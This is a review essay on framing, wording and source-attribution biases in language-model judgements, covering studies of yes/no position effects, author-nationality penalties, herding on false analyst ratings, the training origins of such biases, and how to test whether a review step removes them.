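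*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models' decisions in moral dilemmas depended on whether an option called for a yes or a no, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the first experiment gave 13 dilemmas to 285 people and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). A second experiment, with 474 people, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The pattern also appeared in everyday conflicts taken from a Reddit forum. The models tended to answer no, though the preprint by Cheung, Maier and Lieder lists GPT-4o as an exception.

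Cheung and colleagues also found that models prefer inaction more strongly than people do. This preference is separate from the effect of wording. A model that recommends staying in the meeting under both wordings is consistent, whether or not its advice is good, but a model that answers no when asked whether to stay and no when asked whether to leave contradicts itself.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, accepts that flipping the question shifts models' answers but disputes what the shift means. When "no" is the second option listed, a model that chooses it could be responding to its meaning as a rejection of the proposal, to the word itself or to its position. Any of these could explain why flipping the question changes the model's decision. Earlier, Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling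 "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change moral judgements. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, varied order, labels and framing together in tests of similarity judgements, and found biases from both order and labels.

Huang's solution is a crossed design, in which each factor varies independently of the others. The model reads a dilemma and one possible course of action. Half the questions ask whether it approves of the course and half whether it opposes it. Within each half, "yes" comes first in some prompts and "no" comes first in the others. For a given printed order, the shift is

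$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“approve?”}) - P(\text{no} \mid \text{“oppose?”})$$

Both terms are the chance that the model endorses the course, so a consistent model has $d = 0$. A negative value means a pull towards "no". With $d_Y$ for prompts that print "yes" first and $d_N$ for prompts that print "no" first, the two effects are

$$\text{word} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_Y + d_N), \qquad \text{position} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_Y - d_N)$$

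Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" reverses the position effect but leaves the word effect unchanged. The average of the two shifts is therefore the word effect, and half their difference is the position effect. If the shift is −0.4 with "yes" first ($d_Y$) and −0.2 with "no" first ($d_N$), the word effect is −0.3 and the position effect is −0.1, which is a pull towards the last option. A test that always printed "yes" first would measure a yes-no bias of −0.4, which includes the position effect.

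This still can't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming, since the two always go together in a yes/no question. Huang therefore ran another version with the neutral labels A and B, independently varying the question's direction, the letter that stood for the affirmative answer, and the printed order. Huang calls any preference for affirming that remains after balancing these factors "verdict attachment".

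Huang ran about 1.35 million trials on 20 dilemmas, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations. The largest shift was −0.91, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21, while verdict attachment was close to zero. Printing "no" first would have cut the measured shift to −0.49. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern, with a total shift of −0.74. Some of the planned answers for both models were missing or unreadable, so the exact sizes of the shifts are less certain than their direction.

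In these two models, then, apparent moral reluctance is mostly a preference for a particular word and position on the page. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Luna, also tested with reasoning off. Its total shift was only −0.08, so it would have passed an ordinary test with flipped questions, but its verdict attachment was +0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58), the highest of any model. In yes/no questions, a tendency to affirm may have cancelled out a tendency to avoid the word "yes". The attachment also appeared when Huang replaced A and B with other labels, so those letters probably don't explain it.

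Cheung and colleagues showed that flipping a question can change a model's moral advice, and that people don't share the models' lean towards no. Huang's study doesn't overturn either finding, because it did not run the crossed design on people or on the models from the earlier study. It does seem to weaken the idea of a general lean towards no in moral judgement, since the newer models lean in different directions for different reasons, and Claude Sonnet 5's word effect is towards yes.

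### Close calls move most

Huang's results also show which judgements are most at risk. Where a model strongly favoured one course, both forms of the question usually produced the same decision. Where it was nearly indifferent, the form often decided the matter. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the model endorses a course under the two forms. The model's underlying preference, $\theta$, runs from −1 to +1 and comes from separate numeric ratings. $m$ is the effect of the form, and $s$ is small when the model switches abruptly between rejecting and endorsing as its preference changes.

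If $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, an indifferent model ($\theta = 0$) endorses the course 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. A model with a strong preference ($\theta = 0.8$) endorses it 99% and 95% of the time. The pull is the same in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 4.

A test made up of clear cases can make a judge look steady even when it is susceptible to framing. Huang found this in Gemini 3 Flash, which was near indifference on only three dilemmas. Its overall shift was close to zero, but according to the fitted curve, this was because sizeable word and position effects largely offset each other. Much of a content moderation system's work involves borderline posts, so an error rate measured on obvious examples would probably be too low.

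Numeric ratings were steadier than yes/no answers. Across equivalent rating questions, the typical spread in a model's estimated preference was 0.14 on the scale from −1 to +1, whereas shifts in yes/no answers reached 0.91. These are different statistics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that limiting a model to a one-word answer makes the question's wording matter more.

### The same statement from a different author

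A source label leaves both the text and the question unchanged. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 social, political and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in November 2025.

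When no source was stated, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of rater and writer. Language models wrote all the statements, probably in the balanced style that other language models endorse, so agreement may be lower for text written by people.

Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, 6.18 points compared with no source. On international relations, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.4 points and Grok 2's by 14.2. The drops for Mistral (4.5 points) and o3-mini (2.6) were much smaller, and Mistral's was not statistically significant.

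Individual ratings could fall sharply when the stated source changed. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when the same words were attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation for the second score was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Its score for a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20%, with a similar explanation. Drops of 85 points, like the one for the Taiwan statement, on fewer than a third of the statements would be enough to produce DeepSeek's average drop on international relations.

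The penalty for Chinese authors depends on the topic, and American authors can be penalised too. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to an American, because the proposal didn't match the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from Chinese authors (by 1.2 points) and slightly less with those from Americans (by 1.5). Chinese authors received no visible penalty on environmental topics. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and mark down statements that depart from it.

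That explanation fits the examples well. It means the models were asked whether they agreed with a statement, but sometimes rated whether the statement suited its author. A source can be good evidence when a text reports facts the reader can't check, but it is hard to see why an argument for press freedom would be weaker because a Chinese person made it.

Labels without a nationality mattered far less. Telling the raters that a language model had written the statement changed average agreement by less than one point in either direction. All four raters are old, but the problem probably affects newer models too. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet to score the same policies described as backed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia, and the models' approval depended on the backer.

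### A false rating at the top of a report

Sometimes the source also supplies a verdict. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 reports by stock analysts, each about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). In the first sentence of each report, the analyst rates the company as bullish, neutral or bearish. Hu and Zhao kept that sentence, removed it, or changed the rating to a false one, and asked models for their own rating each time. Their herding score is the share of cases in which the model's rating matches the stated one.

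When the rating was removed from the report, GPT-5 still agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time, since the rest of the report supports the analyst's view. With the rating left in, it agreed 94.6% of the time. When the first sentence gave a false rating, GPT-5 adopted it in 33.5% of cases. The other models did so in between 11% (Gemma 7B) and 60% (Mistral 7B) of cases. Hu and Zhao put the average at about 30%, but their published scores for the 19 models average 38%.

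Some of these matches could be coincidence, because a model might have disagreed with the analyst anyway. GPT-5 disagreed in 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating, so coincidence could explain at most 12.6 points of its 33.5%. The other 20.9 points, at least, came from one false sentence in a long report. Gemma 7B's ordinary disagreements with analysts could explain about all of its matches with the false rating, yet its agreement with analysts rose from 87.6% to 97.6% when it saw the true one. It seems to have used the rating only when the rest of the report supported it.

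A model can't detect that the rating is false, and giving some weight to an analyst's conclusion is reasonable in principle. But in this dataset the analysts' conclusions predicted returns poorly. Analysts rated 72% of the stocks bullish and only 0.3% bearish, while Hu and Zhao classified 30% as bullish, 30% as bearish and 40% as neutral based on later returns. By that classification, the analysts were right 33% of the time, and answering "neutral" every time would have scored 40%. Nearly every model scored between 32 and 34% when shown the analyst's rating, and GPT-5 scored 33.6% without it.

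## Do models inherit these biases from human text?

Models probably inherit these biases in part from human text, though the evidence is weaker for framing than for cognitive biases in general. In the most direct experiment so far, a model's overall pattern of biases depended more on the model it started from than on its later instruction training. But the framing scores from that experiment are hard to trust, and the tendency to answer "no" to moral questions seems to arise late in training.

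### What each stage of training would have to contribute

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on far fewer examples. Instruction tuning uses requests paired with good replies. Preference training, usually done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's comparisons of replies to make the model produce more of what people like.

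A model can inherit a framing effect from human text only if the text contains the same pattern. For example, writers who call a flood "heartbreaking" would also have to treat it as severe. This is plausible, since *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* describes cognitive biases as pervasive in language. The base model would then have to learn the pattern during pretraining. Fine-tuning might only bring it out, by teaching the model to give a score.

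Fine-tuning could also create a framing bias. If framing influences the people who write or rate the replies used in fine-tuning, the model could learn the bias from them rather than from the pretraining text. Fine-tuning could instead produce a bias that people don't have.

### Stronger biases after fine-tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on three biases. One was the certainty effect. Prospect theory explains both this effect and framing, which they did not test. In one example, a model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The control version divides both chances by four, to 20% and 25%. People tend to take the certain $3,000 in the first case but prefer the $4,000 gamble in the second. The bias score is the share of $3,000 choices when that option is certain, minus the share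 when it is not.

The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned successor scored 0.24, and a later one also trained with RLHF scored 0.67. Mistral 7B went from 0.03 to 0.29 with instruction tuning. Belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, mostly grew as well, while results for the third bias were mixed.

Low bias scores in base models don't show that fine-tuning creates these biases, because a model that doesn't understand a task can't show much bias in doing it. In the third test, the base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. With a few examples of the answer format, the base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples. Itzhak and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning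 had created the biases or exposed them.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning with a method they call cross-tuning. They used two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model separately on each dataset. If biases come from pretraining, models with the same base should have similar biases, whereas if they come from instruction data, the similarity should be between models fine-tuned on the same dataset.

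They trained twelve models, repeating each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which set the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. They then tested every model for 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, including its framing test.

Changing only the random seed changed the bias scores considerably. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same Tulu-2 data had framing scores of 0.66, 0.32 and 0.60. On status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, two copies scored about −0.5 and the third scored +0.27. In a comparison of one base model with one tuned model, as in the 2023 study, a difference caused by the seed could therefore look like an effect of the training data.

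To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which grouping put similar models together. One of their measures is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the other group, its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping groups. Grouping by pretrained model gave an average of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Only the first result was statistically significant. So the pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data, but the groups still overlapped a lot. Models that started from different pretrained models were about 12% further apart than models that started from the same one.

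The same ordering appeared in six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, with scores of 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data. This is useful support but can't be conclusive. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

The framing scores alone are less reassuring. The middle columns of this table show averages over the three seeds, and the last column shows the score of the version that the model's own developers fine-tuned.

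| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

The evidence that framing effects come from pretraining looks mixed. In the cross-tuned models, changing the base model moves the framing score by 0.36 to 0.39, while changing the instruction data moves it by at most 0.05, which seems to point strongly to pretraining. But the developers' version of T5, also trained on Flan, scores 0.44, which is four times as high as the cross-tuned copies of T5 and higher than the developers' version of OLMo.

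To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Training T5 more fully on Flan may therefore raise its framing score almost as much as replacing it with OLMo does. If so, the low scores in the table are due more to light fine-tuning than to what T5 learned in pretraining.

The experiment supports a causal claim about instruction data, because the researchers chose which model got which dataset and the choice made little difference. They did not vary the pretraining text independently. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the text. Both were trained on human writing, yet one model's framing scores are about four times the other's. The experiment also leaves out preference training.

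Waight and Yang gave an open model additional pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state, and its answers about Chinese political institutions and leaders became more positive. A slant in the text can therefore pass into a model's answers. But a framing effect is a response to wording rather than an attitude towards a subject. The equivalent test for framing would be to pretrain a model on text in which alarming words and severe judgements don't go together, and see whether its framing gap shrinks.

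### A bias that seems to come from fine-tuning

The lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas does not seem to be inherited from human text. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot version leaned strongly towards "no" and towards inaction, but the base model and Centaur did not.

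If the model had learned this bias from human text, the base model should show it, and if the bias came from imitating people's decisions, Centaur should show it too. People barely show it themselves. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an average gap between yes and no of 4.6 percentage points for people, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models in the study.

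This comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the 2023 one, since a base model may be worse at answering such questions. The prompt format can also affect the results. Chatbots normally use a template that marks who is speaking, and *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) shows that leaving it out can create differences that look like effects of fine-tuning. Without the template, a tuned model seemed slightly more cautious when acting than when judging, even with nothing at stake.

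Fine-tuning can produce a framing bias when the training data favor one. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters correctly rejected only 46% of false claims after training on 2,000 examples. A model with 8 billion parameters needed about 15,000 examples to become that biased. These results don't show how often ordinary chatbot training produces such a bias.

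### What else could move the scores?

Whichever stage a bias comes from, there is a separate question about what the model has learned. Three explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Word associations: emotive words go with high scores | Loaded words shift answers even when the facts settle the matter |
| Acquiescence from preference training | Models say yes to a question and to its opposite, more so after preference training |
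| Sensible use of information | Frames matter when facts are missing and stop mattering once the model has them |

Models could have inherited word associations from human text, since pretraining is the obvious place to learn them. The best evidence for these associations comes from *More or Less Wrong* (2025), which tests models on number comparisons where the right answer is "more", "less" or "equal". Framing words pushed the models into errors in a predictable direction, even though the numbers alone determined the answer. Associations would also explain why all four models tested by Zhou and Zhang gave higher severity scores to emotional headlines, and why some of the shift remained when the models could read the article.

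The evidence on acquiescence is more confusing. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five chatbot models on about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts. Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

However, the published counts suggest that four of the five models do lean towards yes, as people do. Braun compares the number of noes to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" with the number of times the model called clauses void when asked neutrally. This is the wrong baseline, because answering no to that question means the clause is valid. A better check is to add up the yeses to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?". A consistent model answers yes to exactly one of the two, so half its answers are yes. In the English data, yeses make up 60 to 65% of the answers from the two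 Llama models, Mistral and Gemma, and 49% of those from GPT-4o.

Preference training is probably not responsible. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested nine models on survey questions. They found that RLHF made models less sensitive to the wording changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 also leaned towards "no" on moral questions, which is the opposite of acquiescence, the tendency to say yes. Acquiescence also can't explain a change in a severity score, because the model isn't answering a yes/no question.

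There is good evidence that anchoring in language models is a sensible use of information in some settings. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested anchoring in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model. The index used is 0 when a number seen beforehand has no effect and 1 when the model repeats that number. The median index was exactly 0 on general knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, which the model couldn't know. People score about 0.49. With an invented quantity, the number in the prompt is the only clue, so using it is reasonable.

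Headlines had a smaller effect when models could read the article, which also fits this explanation, although the article may just have made the loaded words a smaller share of the text. Sensible use of information can't explain the errors with numbers, or why a judge changes its verdict on a comment when the question switches from "toxic" to "non-toxic". The headline results most likely come from a mixture of word associations and reasonable guesswork, in proportions that nobody has measured.

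### Why a human-like answer proves little

A model can give the same answers as people for different reasons. For example, the correlations in WildFrame could arise because people and models both responded to the defect described in the added clause.

The human text that models learn from also describes the framing experiments themselves. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B the disease problem and measured how much more often it chose the sure option under gain wording than under loss wording. The difference was 0.02 when the prompt presented the problem as a routine task and 0.62 when the prompt named the experiment, compared with about 0.50 in people. On an invented logistics problem, naming the experiment raised the difference from 0.02 to 0.79, so the model was not just repeating the famous result. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and produced answers that fit.

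The model's knowledge of the bias also comes from human text, but knowing about a bias is different from having it. The result covers only one model and one scenario of each kind. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings, which could have hidden a real susceptibility to framing.

Framing may affect some models in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan suggests that preference tuning may have overcorrected for framing, though not for anchoring, which ran in the human direction in all seven models. If the reversed framing effect is real and not a product of the scoring formula, copying people can't fully explain the models' biases.

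Differences between model families are better evidence against a single cause. Developers all train on large amounts of human writing, so a bias that came from human writing in general should run in the same direction in every model. In Huang's tests of yes/no questions, all 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias, but the mix of biases varied, and neither newer nor larger models were consistently better. In the main test, Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the option printed last, while both Gemini models favoured the one printed first. Something more specific than human text, such as the particular training data or the fine-tuning method, must account for that difference.

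Other framing effects are more uniform across models. *DeFrame* (2026), a study of social bias, found that several models tended to share the same framing preference on a given task. On one stereotype test, for instance, models were generally more vulnerable to negative wording. Effects like these could still plausibly come from human text, even if that shared source can't explain why some models favour "yes" and others "no".

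### Evidence from inside the network

A few researchers have looked for these biases in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a bias. The classifiers were right 97.8% of the time on average. They then shifted the activations away from the "biased" direction while the model was running, which reduced biased answers by 26 to 32%.

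Judgement biases such as anchoring, and biases caused by how information is presented, needed a strong intervention in the early layers. Social biases and the tendency to pick the first option needed only a weak intervention in the middle layers. This suggests that the biases don't all work through one mechanism.

However, the two kinds of prompt differed in an explicit instruction to trust or doubt a mental shortcut, so the classifiers may have detected that instruction rather than bias. The shift in activations could also work much like a warning to be careful. Huang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the bias directions in Llama and Qwen, but this doesn't show that the two models work differently, because separately trained networks have no shared coordinates in which to compare directions.

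*It's How You Ask* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another to see which layers change the answer. Each of the 1,034 pairs of prompts made the same request twice, once in language associated with women and once in language associated with men. Patching the early layers of the 28-layer model had the largest effect, and information about the wording was clearest at layer 5. This is some evidence that wording affects the answer from early on, though a large effect in the early layers is unsurprising because replacing their activations is close to replacing the prompt itself.

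Researchers can't tell from a bias's location in a trained model whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because both change the same layers. To find out, they would have to look for the same internal pattern in the base model and again after each round of fine-tuning.

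## What would show that a review step has removed a framing effect?

A review step has removed a framing effect if, after the review, two wordings of the same facts get the same score and events that really differ still get different scores. Comparing the framing gap before and after the review tests only the first condition. A tester also has to show that the reflection caused the change, since asking again without prompting reflection might have done the same.

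### Crossing the wording with the review

The minimum experiment uses matched pairs, such as a neutral and an alarming headline for each event, and collects four scores per event: one for each headline before the review and one for each after it. If $s$ is a first score and $r$ a reviewed score, the change for event $i$ is

$$d_i = \bigl[r(\text{alarming}_i) - r(\text{neutral}_i)\bigr] - \bigl[s(\text{alarming}_i) - s(\text{neutral}_i)\bigr]$$

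The average of $d_i$ over all events is the framing gap after review minus the gap before it. If alarming wording raised the first scores, a negative average means it raises the reviewed scores less, or lowers them.

The model needs to review the neutral headlines too, because reviewing can change scores for reasons unrelated to framing. If reviewing makes the model half a point more lenient about everything, the scores for both versions fall and the average gap between them stays the same. A tester who had the model review only the alarming headlines could mistake that half-point fall for a correction.

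As in any matched-pair test, the model should score each version in a separate conversation, and both versions should state the same background facts. When the versions match less closely, as in most pairs from the Chinese headline study, the model may be right to score them differently, and a review that removed the whole gap would discard information.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model rates the severity of events from 1 to 5. On the first pass, neutral headlines average 3.0 and alarming ones 3.8, a gap of 0.8. The test also includes events whose facts differ, such as a flood that damages five homes and one that destroys 5,000. The serious events score 2.6 points higher than the minor ones. The table shows three possible results of the review step.

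| | Neutral | Alarming | Framing gap | Grave minus minor | Gap ÷ real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.31 |
| Outcome A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| Outcome B | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Outcome C | 3.3 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 2.6 | −0.15 |

In outcome A the bias has shrunk by three quarters, and the model still tells grave events from minor ones.

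Outcome B has the same gap, but the review has only compressed the scores. Moving every score three quarters of the way towards 3.4, whatever the wording, would produce almost exactly these numbers. The framing gap is now slightly larger relative to the difference between grave and minor events. If neutral headlines about grave events averaged 4.3 on the first pass, they would now average about 3.6, so software that flags events rated 4 or above would miss most of them. Stretching the scores back to their old range would also restore the framing gap.

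Outcome C is an over-correction, because the model now rates events as less severe when the headline is alarming. The gap changed by −1.2 points, twice as much as in outcome A, so a tester who reported only the change would rank C as the best result. A report therefore needs the gaps before and after the review as well as the change.

Compression can also mislead a tester who counts how often a judge gives the same verdict. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out in *JudgeSense* that a judge that nearly always answers yes will nearly always agree with itself, so they also report agreement beyond what chance would produce. For severity scores, the pairs of grave and minor events provide the equivalent check.

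The check would be better with more than two levels of severity. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested a method for detecting harmful changes in models by creating changes of known strength. Kaplan varied the share of harmful advice in the training data from 0 to 100% and looked at how much was needed before the method detected a change. Someone testing severity scores could similarly describe floods that damage 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 homes, and see whether the scores still rise at each step after review.

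### Separating reflection from a second try

An ordinary review differs from a first score in at least two ways: the model can see its earlier score, and it is asked to reflect. Varying these independently gives four kinds of second pass.

| | No instruction to reflect | Instruction to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| First score hidden | Fresh rescoring | Blind review |
| First score visible | Plain second look | Ordinary review |

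Fresh rescoring, in which the model gets the original prompt again, shows what a second try does by itself. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows how much this control can matter in tests of small models that write code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of 378 programming tasks at the first attempt. It solved 68.8% with up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test results, and 74.9% when Verma gave it only the original task again up to eight times. Without the second comparison, the 12.2-point gain from the first method could have been credited to feedback. In the largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, the two methods performed about equally well.

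More attempts can only help with code, because a test identifies the successful one. Severity scores have no such test, so rescoring a headline should leave the average framing gap unchanged. Rescoring is still a useful control because it shows how far the gap moves by chance. Kaplan ran a similar null test, asking 40 model set-ups the same questions twice. On one set of questions, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points although nothing had changed.

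Rescoring also guards against regression to the mean. If a tester reviews only the pairs with the largest gaps on the first pass, those gaps will tend to be smaller the second time whether or not the model reflects, because some of them were large partly by chance.

Hiding the first score matters because a visible score can act as an anchor. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that the text was a revision and had a prior score, which was a random number below 4. The note lowered the average score in seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points in GPT-4.1 and 0.71 in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The note also included an attempt number, so the prior score may not account for the whole drop.

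In a framing test, a visible first score could preserve the gap between the two versions by pulling the neutral version's second score towards 3.0 and the alarming version's towards 3.8. If a review that hides the first score shrinks the gap and an ordinary review doesn't, the visible score is probably preserving the gap. If a second scoring without the instruction to reflect shrinks the gap as much as an ordinary review does, the instruction adds nothing.

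Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a warning to disregard prior scores, using one summary scored by GPT-4.1. With the warning, ratings hardly depended on whether the prior score was high or low. But the note giving a prior score still lowered ratings by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. A tester who checked only whether higher prior scores produced higher ratings would have concluded that the warning worked.

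The length of the review may have its own effect. Kaplan found that reasoning before answering could hide the effects of harmful training, and that replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler seemed to hide about half as much. That estimate is uncertain and concerns a different problem, but a condition with filler of the same length as the review would be easy to add. All the conditions should start from the same first scores, so that differences between them can't come from the starting point. Verma's conditions similarly started from the same first attempts.

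### Counting events instead of calls

Because a model's answers vary, a tester should score each version several times and average the results within each event. More calls make each event's average more precise, but they don't add events. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the statistics for the similar case of a model that answers each test question several times. Applied to $n$ events with $K$ sets of calls each, the standard error of the average change is

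$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}}$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much the true change varies from event to event, and $\sigma$ measures the random noise in one set of four scores.

With invented values of 0.6 for $\tau$ and 0.85 for $\sigma$, one set of calls for each of 60 events gives a standard error of 0.13 points, and five sets per event give 0.09. A hundred sets per event would only reduce it to 0.08, whereas five sets per event on 240 events would give 0.05. A tester who wrongly treated the 300 sets from 60 events as independent would report 0.06 instead of 0.09. Errors of this kind can be larger in practice. In one reading test, the standard error tripled when Miller accounted for many of the questions being about the same passage.

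Kapetanovic and colleagues follow this principle by basing their uncertainty on the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 valid scores they collected. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains when this approach is needed. It distinguishes the score on a fixed set of questions from the expected score on similar questions, which is more uncertain. A claim that reflection removes framing effects from news scores is about news in general, so its uncertainty has to account for the choice of events.

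Repeating calls is better than turning off the model's randomness, which Miller advises against. Suppose a model rates a neutral headline 4 in 49% of calls and an alarming version 4 in 51%, and rates each 3 in the rest. The average ratings differ by 0.02 points. With the randomness off, the model always gives its most likely rating, which is 3 for the neutral headline and 4 for the alarming one, so the difference becomes a full point.

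A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is gone. If the gap after review is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.15, its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.30, so a sizeable bias could remain. Kaplan checks whether the whole 90% interval fits inside a range of gaps small enough to ignore. The tester should choose that range before seeing the data, which Kaplan admits not having done. With a limit of 0.1 points either way, outcome A would count as a reduction rather than a removal, even if it were measured perfectly.

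### Testing more than one prompt

A reminder to "watch for bias" is only one way to ask for a review, and another wording might give a different result. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five versions of each scoring instruction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and averaged 0.24 or 0.40 across versions (the paper gives both figures). People rated the versions 76 out of 100 for equivalence, so some may have asked for slightly different things. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining scores from several prompts.

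Bellibatlu and colleagues found a smaller effect from rewording. They asked 25 judges to assess 880 items, using two wordings of the instruction and repeating each one. Rewording reduced agreement more than repetition alone did, by 18 percentage points for ratings from 1 to 5 and by 3 to 6 points for choices between two answers.

Their data also show a risk in using agreement to measure a review's success. On the ratings, Claude Haiku gave the same score 99.8% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded, a loss of 20.6 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 5.4 points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, because its scores already changed often when the prompt was repeated. A review that only made scores noisier could therefore shrink this loss and look like an improvement. An average framing gap is safer because random errors tend to cancel out.

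The choice of model can matter more than the choice of prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analyses a safety test in which differences between judge models accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and prompt wording alone for under 0.5%. A further 12% came from prompts that affected some judges differently from others. Across the paper's safety and political applications, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included such differences. Testing one review prompt on one model therefore provides little evidence about reflection in general.

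Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid methods of marking answers, which can reject a correct answer because of its phrasing. A similar error can occur when software reads the score from a review step. A model may write "I first gave this a 4, but a 3 is fairer", and software that takes the first number will record no change. If a model refuses to score one version of a headline, the tester should drop the whole pair and report how often this happened.

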